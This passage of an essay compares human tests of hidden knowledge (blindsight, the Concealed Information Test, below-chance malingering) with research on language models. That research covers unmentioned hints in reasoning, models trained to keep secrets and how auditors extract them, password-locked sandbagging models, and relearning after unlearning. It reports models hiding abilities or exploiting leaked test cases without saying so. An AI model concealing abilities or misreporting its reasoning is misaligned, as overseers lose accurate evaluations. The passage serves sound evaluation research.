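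The improvement did not carry over to single photos. In the second session, Herschel recognised 11 of 60 before he saw the groups and 9 of 60 afterwards. This is consistent with a weak signal that sometimes becomes strong enough to report. Munakata proposed something similar for infants, whose memory may be strong enough to guide looking but not reaching.

### Guessing correctly in blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, can leave a person blind in part of their field of view. Some people with this damage can still guess correctly about things they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight.

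How much of this ability appears depends on how the patient responds. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, an early patient, DB, moved his eyes only roughly towards where a light had flashed, but reached for it with a finger much more accurately. DB could also tell an X from an O. Later tests suggested that he was using the direction of the lines rather than the shapes, because he could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides.

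Many researchers think blindsight shows that people can make deliberate visual choices without any awareness of what they see. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that patients have some conscious vision, but that it is so poor and unusual that they are reluctant to call it seeing, which in signal detection theory is called having a strict criterion.

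The most studied patient, GY, had a criterion c of about 2 when he had to say whether a stimulus was present. It was close to 0 when he had to choose which of two time intervals contained it. Suppose that a patient with a criterion of 2 can detect a stimulus with a d′ of 2. The patient will report it on

Φ(d′/2 − c) = Φ(−1) ≈ 16%

of the occasions when it appears, but will choose the correct interval

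Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 92%

of the time. A strict criterion can therefore produce accurate guesses and frequent denials from the same signal.

The wording of the question also changes what patients report. GY responded to almost nothing in his blind area when researchers told him to press a button if he saw something, but he responded across large parts of that area when they told him to press it if he was aware of something. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, found a similar effect in a patient called GR. She showed typical blindsight when she could answer only yes or no, but when she rated the clarity of her experience on a four-point scale, her above-chance performance seemed to depend on vague conscious vision.

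Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that cautious answering does not explain all the evidence. In one experiment, researchers weakened the images on GY's good side until he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness 43% of the time on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers on both sides, so he was not generally more cautious about the blind one. But when he bet, he was worse at telling his right answers from his wrong ones on the blind side.

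Phillips answers that equal accuracy does not mean equal experience. A colour-blind driver may know from the position of the lit lamp that a traffic light means stop, and so give the same answer as other drivers without seeing the same thing. GY might likewise have used different criteria for two very different experiences.

Both sides also cite the patient SL. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested her with two ways of reporting awareness. Phillips notes that SL did no better than chance when she reported no experience on a four-point scale. Michel and Lau point out that she was at chance on four of the five tasks, yet reported awareness more than half the time. She may have been reporting only that something had appeared, without knowing what it was.

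In *Better methods won't achieve consensus*, Phillips argues that better measurements cannot settle the dispute unless researchers first agree on how criteria relate to consciousness. The dispute matters less for a test of knowledge, because both sides accept that GY's choices drew on visual information and that a researcher who relied on his denials would have missed this.

### The Concealed Information Test

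Bauer adapted his experiment from the Concealed Information Test, once called the guilty knowledge test. Examiners use it to check whether a suspect recognizes details that only someone with knowledge of the crime should know. For example, an examiner might ask whether the thief took a watch, a ring, a necklace, a bracelet or a brooch, while recording the suspect's skin conductance, breathing and heart rate. A suspect who knows it was the watch will tend to react more strongly to it than to the other items, while one who doesn't know has no reason to.

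Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, contrasts the Concealed Information Test with the lie detector test American police usually use, which includes direct questions such as "Did you do it?" An innocent person may find that question as stressful as a guilty person does. In the Concealed Information Test, nervousness should affect all the items about equally.

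The number of questions and options therefore determines how often an uninformed person will fail by chance. With six questions of five options each, the probability that such a person reacts most to the relevant item on four or more questions is

15 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8² + 6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7%. Requiring only three strong reactions would raise this to 9.9%. The stricter rule also misses more people who have the knowledge. If an informed person reacts most to the relevant item 60% of the time, they will do so on at least four questions only 54% of the time.

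These are the error rates from laboratory studies and from the only two field studies that Ben-Shakhar found. The average for laboratory studies comes from a review cited in *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*.

| Study | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Lykken's first experiment, with staged crimes | 12% | 0% |
| Average of laboratory studies | 17% | 4% |
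| Israeli police cases, skin conductance only | 42% | 2% |
| Israeli police cases, skin conductance and breathing | 20% | 5% |

The police tests produced few false positives but missed many people who knew the details of the crime. If half of all suspects knew those details, a suspect cleared by the skin test would still have a 30% chance of knowing them.

The Israeli examiners used only about two questions per suspect, which may explain many of the misses. Suppose they had asked two questions with five options each and counted a suspect as informed only if the relevant item produced the strongest reaction both times. An uninformed person would be wrongly counted as informed 4% of the time, but the informed person in the earlier example would be identified only 36% of the time. The examiners had also just given the suspects another lie detector test, which may have dulled their reactions.

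Japanese police give about 5,000 concealed information tests a year, according to *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012). In one set of real cases where later investigation confirmed that the suspects knew the relevant details, skin conductance revealed this knowledge on 52.5% of individual questions and heart rate on 49.5%. Examiners combine several measures, which should detect it more often.

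Before asking about the crime, examiners have the suspect memorise a number on a card and then check for a reaction to that number. This shows which measures work for that person. One study found that about a quarter of people have no skin response to this kind of stimulus, so a flat reading from them would be weak evidence of what they know. Suspects can also disguise their reactions, for example by pressing their toes against the floor when they hear the irrelevant items.

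The low false-positive rate depends on innocent people not knowing the relevant details. If newspapers have reported that the thief took a watch, an innocent reader may react to it too. In one study of innocent people who knew such details, about half failed the test even when the examiner asked what they had done instead of what they knew. Japanese examiners therefore show suspects all the items beforehand and drop any question if the suspect can pick out the relevant item. Even without a leak, a reaction shows that someone recognises a detail, but not how they learned it.

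Examiners can also use the method to find an answer they do not know, such as where a suspect hid a weapon. They then cannot give the answer away, but errors are more likely. In *Detecting Concealed Information from Groups Using a Dynamic Questioning Approach*, researchers tried to find the location of a mock attack that each group of volunteers had planned. They identified the right location for 35% of the groups and a wrong one for 20%, and reached no decision about the rest.

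### Scores below chance

Some people exaggerate a loss of memory or sight, for example to win compensation. An examiner can show them a picture, then show it again beside a new one and ask which they saw before. Someone with no memory of the pictures should be right about half the time. Someone who remembers them but wants to appear impaired may deliberately choose wrong answers and score well below half.

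On 100 such items, a person who guesses will get 35 or fewer right only about 0.2% of the time. A score that low is strong evidence that the person could tell the right answers from the wrong ones, but it does not always mean that they were faking. In one experiment, a pattern appeared in one of two places, and GY had to choose the other. When the pattern had high contrast, he was right only 38% of the time. Phillips suggests that GY chose the place with the stronger signal and switched to the other only when he was sure he had seen something.

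Many people who exaggerate do not score this low. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that a substantial proportion deliberately answer at random, which puts their scores near 50%. People who avoid some of the right answers may also escape detection. Someone who deliberately answers 20 of the 100 items wrongly and guesses the rest will average 40 and score 35 or below only about 16% of the time.

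Clinicians therefore also use tests so easy that most people with brain injuries score well above chance. *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* (2014) treats scores at or near chance on these tests as invalid. Scores just below the usual pass mark are harder to interpret, because some patients may score that low from real impairment. The same problem arises when a language model deliberately underperforms, since a score far below chance would show that the model had the answers but a score near chance would not.

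### Hints that models do not mention

Some patients with prosopagnosia classify a printed name faster or slower depending on which face appears beside it, even though they cannot recognise the face. Researchers use a similar design to find influences that language models leave out of their written reasoning. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Because they added the hint, they have a record of what changed, which they lack when they look for unspoken test awareness.

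Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared models trained to reason before answering with models without that training. When a hint influenced its answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the influence 59% of the time, while a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training did so 7% of the time. Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (2026) also notes that the study used only hints that relied on a model's tendency to agree with the user, so the rates for other hints could be quite different.

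Models can also fail to mention information that no researcher meant to give them. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites examples from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). In some, models solving programming problems exploited leaked test cases without disclosing it.

Models can give different answers when asked the same question twice, so some switches to the hinted option happen by chance. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 20 of 100 questions, but would have switched on 5 of those without the hint. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 9 of the 20 cases, it appears to mention the hint 45% of the time, but the rate among the 15 switches that the hint caused could be as high as 60%. Researchers can estimate the number of chance switches by asking the questions again without a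 hint.

If a model doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer, its written reasoning is incomplete, but the model wasn't necessarily trying to hide anything. The hint may have made one option more probable without the model representing it as a reason, much as a face can affect a patient's reaction time without the patient knowing whose it is. Chua and Evans also found signs that training with reward models makes models less likely to describe such influences.

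### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues studied deliberate concealment by training models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Other researchers had trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, but these models hid a fact or an instruction:

| Secret | How the model acquired it | How the model used it |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | From training conversations with hints about the word, which never included the word itself | It gave hints about the word |
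| The user's gender | From training answers that assumed one gender | It gave advice suited to that gender |
| An instruction, such as to reply in Polish | From an encoded message in the prompt | It followed the instruction |

The models used their secrets about as well as ordinary models that had the same information in their prompts. This confirmed that they had the knowledge before anyone tried to extract it.

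A smaller language model then acted as an auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for, read an exchange with the secret-keeping model and guessed the secret. The researchers could score every guess because they knew the right answer.

The most effective methods used the text the model wrote, not its hidden states. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret might not apply. With these methods, the auditor was right more than 90% of the time about the user's gender and about the encoded instruction. For gender, guessing would have been right half the time, since the auditor had only two options.

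Writing the start of the model's reply is rather like making a blindsight patient choose between two intervals, because it removes the option of saying there is nothing to report. But a model without a secret might also complete the sentence with something plausible, so an investigator who did not know the truth would need to try the same opening on a version of the model without the suspected secret.

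These methods worked less well for the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word. They worked noticeably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

Cywiński and colleagues also gave the auditor information extracted from the models' hidden states with the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. With ordinary prompts, this usually helped the auditor guess the secret. The same information from the original models, which had not learned the secrets, did not help and sometimes misled the auditor. The improvement therefore came from what the secret-keeping models had learned, not just from the text or the auditor's own knowledge. The encoded instruction was a partial exception, because the original model could already decode some messages.

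The hidden states were less useful when the prompt asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without recalling the secret, so the secret may be stored in its weights but absent from its hidden states. An investigator is more likely to find the secret while the model is doing something that requires it, such as giving a hint.

The way researchers plant a secret can also make it unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the models with the secret word or gender only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the models' hidden states towards the secret in general and made the word especially easy to detect. They then retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones. Each secret still came from a single round of fine-tuning, and the researchers expect that secrets learned through longer,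 more varied training could be spread more widely through a model's hidden states, making them harder to find.

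## Teaching and practice as a test of prior knowledge

Someone who cannot name the capital of Australia may answer "Canberra" as soon as they hear that it begins with C. They must have known most of the answer already, because the first letter alone is not enough to work out the name. Teaching can test for prior knowledge in the same way. If a little help produces a large improvement, the learner probably had some of the knowledge beforehand. But the help may have given away the answer, or the learner may just learn quickly, so a researcher has to rule out both.

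### Test, teach and retest

Speech therapists and psychologists use a method called dynamic assessment. In the version common in research, the examiner tests a child, teaches the skill and tests the child again. In clinical practice, the examiner gives hints and adapts them to the child during the assessment. *Validation and normative data for a new dynamic instrument* traces the method to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with guidance.

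*Tutorial*, a guide for speech therapists, explains that the method suits children who speak several languages. Suppose two children do badly on a French vocabulary test, one because of a language disorder and the other because the family speaks Turkish at home. If an examiner teaches both children some new words, the child from the Turkish-speaking family should learn them at a normal rate.

*Integrating Curriculum-Based Dynamic Assessment in Computerized Adaptive Testing* describes a study of 24 children with language impairments in which a dynamic test had better predictive validity than a standardised one. Because all the children had impairments, the study could not show how well the test distinguishes them from children without impairments. For diagnosis, *A new dynamic word learning task to diagnose language disorder* cites a convention that sensitivity and specificity are good above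 90% and unacceptable below 80%.

A child who quickly learns completely new words shows an ability to learn, not prior knowledge of those words. To test for prior knowledge, the examiner needs to compare how fast the child learns material they may already know with how fast they learn equally difficult material they cannot already know.

### Gesture and speech

Children sometimes express ideas in gesture that they don't express in speech. In one task, an examiner shows a child two equal rows of checkers, then spreads one row out. *Gestures can help children learn mathematics* describes a child who says that the spread-out row now has more checkers "because you moved them", while pointing to the first checker in each row, then the second in each row, and so on. The child is pairing the checkers one to one, an important step towards understanding that the numbers are still equal.

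Church and Goldin-Meadow studied such mismatches in 1986 and linked them to readiness to learn. In 1988, Perry and colleagues extended the work to children aged 9 to 12 explaining their answers to mathematical equivalence problems, such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5. *Integrating Embodied Cognition and Information Processing* reports that mismatches were more common on these problems than on easier ones like the checkers task, and that they again indicated which children were ready to learn.

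Here the researcher predicts from children's gestures who will learn, and the teaching tests that prediction. This guards against reading too much into the gestures, since a misreading should not predict who will learn. But children who produce mismatches might be better learners in general. To address this, researchers could test whether a mismatch on one kind of problem predicts learning on that kind more than on others.

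### Savings

Hermann Ebbinghaus measured memory in 1885 by relearning lists of nonsense syllables. If a list first takes time L to learn and later takes time L_t to relearn, the savings are

Q = (L − L_t) / L.

If a learner takes 20 minutes to learn a list and 12 minutes to relearn it, the savings are 0.4, even if the learner could not recall a single syllable before starting again. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* explains that savings of 1 mean no forgetting and savings of 0 mean the earlier learning gave no advantage.

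*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* found a pattern of forgetting very similar to Ebbinghaus's, except that savings after 31 days were much lower. The researchers suggest that their participant may have learned more lists in between, which interfered with the old ones. How fast a person learns lists can also change over weeks of practice, so relearning an old list is best compared with learning a new one at the same time.

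Savings in relearning can also reveal traces of a lost language. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of people born in Korea and adopted in Sweden or the Netherlands. The adoptees had no conscious memory of Korean, yet they relearned its sound contrasts unusually fast. The advantage did not extend to grammar.

Plantinga and colleagues reproduced the effect in speech recognition models. They trained models on German, then switched them to French until their accuracy on German was no better than with scrambled audio. When the researchers taught them German again, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned English and then French. Learning English first therefore saved only about 2%, so most of the advantage came from the earlier German training.

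The advantage depended mainly on the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. The models had therefore kept something that helped them learn German, but not a hidden ability to understand it. Savings show that some trace remains, but further tests are needed to establish what it contains.

### The elicitation gap

With language models, researchers can help by improving the prompt, adding worked examples or fine-tuning briefly. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows on a test and the most it can be brought to show:

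G = P_best − P_test.

P_best depends on what kinds of help researchers allow and how much. Nobody can try every prompt and training method, so researchers can measure only the best score they have found. Suppose a model scores 30% with a plain prompt, 45% with a better one and 70% after fine-tuning. The measured gap is 40 points, but if some untried method would have produced 85%, the true gap is 55 points.

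The measured gap is a lower bound only if the best score is accurate. If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and researchers test each on a different set of 100 questions, the best will score about 58% on average by luck. As when choosing a probe's layer, researchers should choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another. The help also must not have taught the model the answers.

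Prompts vary greatly in how much they reveal of what a model knows. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall of facts by only 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of questions. But a few worked examples greatly improved a small Qwen model's answers to the logic questions discussed earlier.

Published studies often leave out the details needed to judge the gap. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. It also cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the elicitation method mattered much more than the model's version on some agentic tasks.

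### Password-locked models

To measure how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training capable models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated the poor answers of a much weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and exhibits the ability if it performs well on the prompts actually used. Without the password, a locked model possesses the ability but does not exhibit it.

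They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. On tasks that required long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example often restored most of the hidden performance, though one example could hardly have taught a model to program. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because choosing one of four options conveys at most 2 bits, while a full solution demonstrates a whole way of answering. Examples from one subject also tended to restore performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

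The quality of the examples mattered. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from another fairly weak model, Llama 7B, as examples, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions of a safety evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude.

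If good examples are unavailable, evaluators can let a model try problems and reward correct answers. This restored most of the hidden programming ability, but it worked less well in mathematics, where one locked model produced too few correct answers to reward because it imitated a model that solved very few problems.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could tell locked models from honest ones. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of them locked, and another team tried to identify the locked ones. Using transcripts, prompts and probes, the second team classified one of the five correctly. Once it could also fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

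A single demonstration of each task restored the locked models' full performance, including on one task the team did not have time to try during the game. But honest models improved too, by 10 points in some cases. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves it had seen.

One locked model gained about 35 points on a set of hacking challenges, but the password raised its score by only 13. The other 22 or so points may have come from new learning or from an ability the password did not unlock, so the size of an improvement does not show how much a model was concealing.

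Testing a model on a different task from the one demonstrated reduces the risk that the demonstration itself teaches the tested skill, but it did not reliably identify the locked models. A demonstration of a science question raised one locked model's tic-tac-toe score by 41 points. The other locked model, which hid only one ability, showed almost no transfer between tasks. An honest model gained 10 points on reasoning questions after a programming demonstration.

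Taylor and colleagues also trained the models not to refuse requests, a method that had restored locked abilities in earlier work, including a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues. It did not help here, perhaps because earlier studies often used requests closer to the test tasks. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the evaluation tasks themselves to remove possible sandbagging. Such training suits evaluators who want to know what a model can do, even if it cannot show whether the model was concealing anything.

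### Relearning after removal

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. If the model then fails to answer questions about the subject, the knowledge may be gone or only harder to reach. Teaching the same facts again would resemble Ebbinghaus's method, but the model could learn the answers from the lessons.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by splitting the facts into two sets. They applied unlearning to both, retrained the model on one set and tested it on the other. Learning when other events happened does not tell a model whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, so a correct answer suggests that the fact was still in the weights. They measured

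recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts that models had learned in their original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method tested, as long as the model still performed well on other subjects. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing contributes to both scores. If the original model scored 75% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 66%. Without the 25 points expected from guessing, the scores would be 50 and 41 points, and the recovery rate would be 82%.

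Deeb and Roger also checked whether the retraining itself taught the answers. They invented people with random birth years, took a model that had never been trained on these people, and retrained it on some of the birth years. Its accuracy on the other people's birth years was at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

In another test, the researchers taught a model the invented birth years and then applied unlearning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, that is about what a model that had never known the facts would achieve. These two methods may therefore have really removed the facts, which the model had learned only in a brief round of fine-tuning.

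A low recovery rate does not prove that the facts are gone. If a model hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some of them might not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case for this test by making a model hide some people's birth years but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden years fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

Sometimes even training on unrelated text can restore unlearned knowledge. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), fine-tuning on general web pages restored performance on biology questions, in most cases within 100 steps. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with a similar sentence structure restored more unlearned knowledge than text on the same topic. An evaluator who retrained a model only on related topics could therefore miss knowledge the model still has.

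### Separating teaching from eliciting

Comparing the model with one that never had the knowledge helps show how much the training taught it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) produced such models by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on that material, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

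The comparison between unlearning and filtering depends on how thorough the filtering was. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), unlearned models improved almost immediately when researchers retrained them on biomedical papers, while models trained on filtered data improved gradually. A model trained with the relevant tokens removed needed 13 times as much text to recover as the largest unlearned model. A model trained with the relevant documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much, perhaps because the remaining documents still contained some medical knowledge.

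Learning curves can help even without a second model. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learned to answer correctly much more slowly on facts that were new to them than on facts they already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a similar pattern. In the first one or two passes through the training data, a model learned the question format and reached 93% accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set. It learned the new facts later, and its accuracy on those known facts then fell by about 15 points. So an early jump in accuracy is more likely than a slow climb to reflect existing knowledge.

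Practice with a question could also help a model learn the answer faster, even if the model has no memory of that answer. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) controlled for this by teaching models wrong answers to some questions. The models were later faster at relearning correct answers they had once known than at learning new ones. They had no detectable head start on questions for which they had first learned a wrong answer.

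Fast learning is stronger evidence that a model already knew something than slow learning is that it didn't. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a small network relearned most suppressed rules much faster than an untrained network could learn them. After longer training on other data, it relearned some of them more slowly than an untrained network would. *DETER* (2026) shows that developers can also make a model more resistant to learning a topic than filtering its training data alone would, so the model could look more ignorant than one that had never seen the topic.

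Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, express the learning curve as an amount of information. They add up the surprisal of each correct answer just before the model trains on it, then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

EDL = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_n) − n × S_final.

Suppose two models train on 100 yes-or-no questions, and both go from 1 bit of surprisal per answer to 0.1 bits. The first reaches 0.1 bits after five questions, so its total surprisal is 14.5 bits and its EDL is 4.5. The second improves steadily throughout, for a total of about 55 bits and an EDL of 45. Their final scores are the same, but the second model took in ten times as much information from training. A low EDL suggests that the ability was already present, though a single example can sometimes teach a simple rule.

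The size of the change to a model's weights also limits how much training can have added. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), large models trained with rewards often did nearly as well with changes of less than a kilobyte as with full fine-tuning. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, which is too little to store many new facts but enough to make a different way of answering more likely.

### Training with random rewards

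Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, kept the right answers out of the training signal altogether by giving rewards at random. They compared two saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more specialised data. Both versions trained on the same written attempts at arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards:

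| Source of the attempts | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average change (points) | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Random rewards usually helped only a little, and the 80% comes from the best of 16 runs. Picking that run requires the right answers, but the choice supplies at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. That is far too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the later version must already have had most of what it needed.

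An ordinary test can miss differences that training reveals. Two versions of OLMo both scored 3.5% before Mao and colleagues trained them by rewarding correct answers. In their best runs, one then reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that Qwen2.5-Math improved on well-known mathematics tests after training with random rewards because the training brought out memorised answers instead of reasoning. Mao and colleagues used newly generated problems, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for their results. In both cases the answers came from the model, but only reasoning would help it with new problems.

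### Planted locks and natural gaps

Password-locked models may make elicitation look easier than it usually is. Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so further fine-tuning can easily undo a lock that was added this way. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small networks that learned to apply a series of simple functions to numbers. Networks trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks that acquired it through fine-tuning.

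The hidden ability may also be unusually easy to bring out, because Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the tasks well whenever the password appeared. A password lock can also rely on one simple rule, such as checking for the password, while a natural failure may have several causes that a single example would not fix.

One success on a locked model is therefore little evidence of how often the same method would miss an ability that no one had deliberately hidden. Questions like the one about the Volvo B58 would be a more natural test, because no one had trained the model to hide the answer that the probe ranked first. Researchers could fine-tune the model on unrelated questions about products and see whether it began to give that answer, which the training examples could not have supplied.
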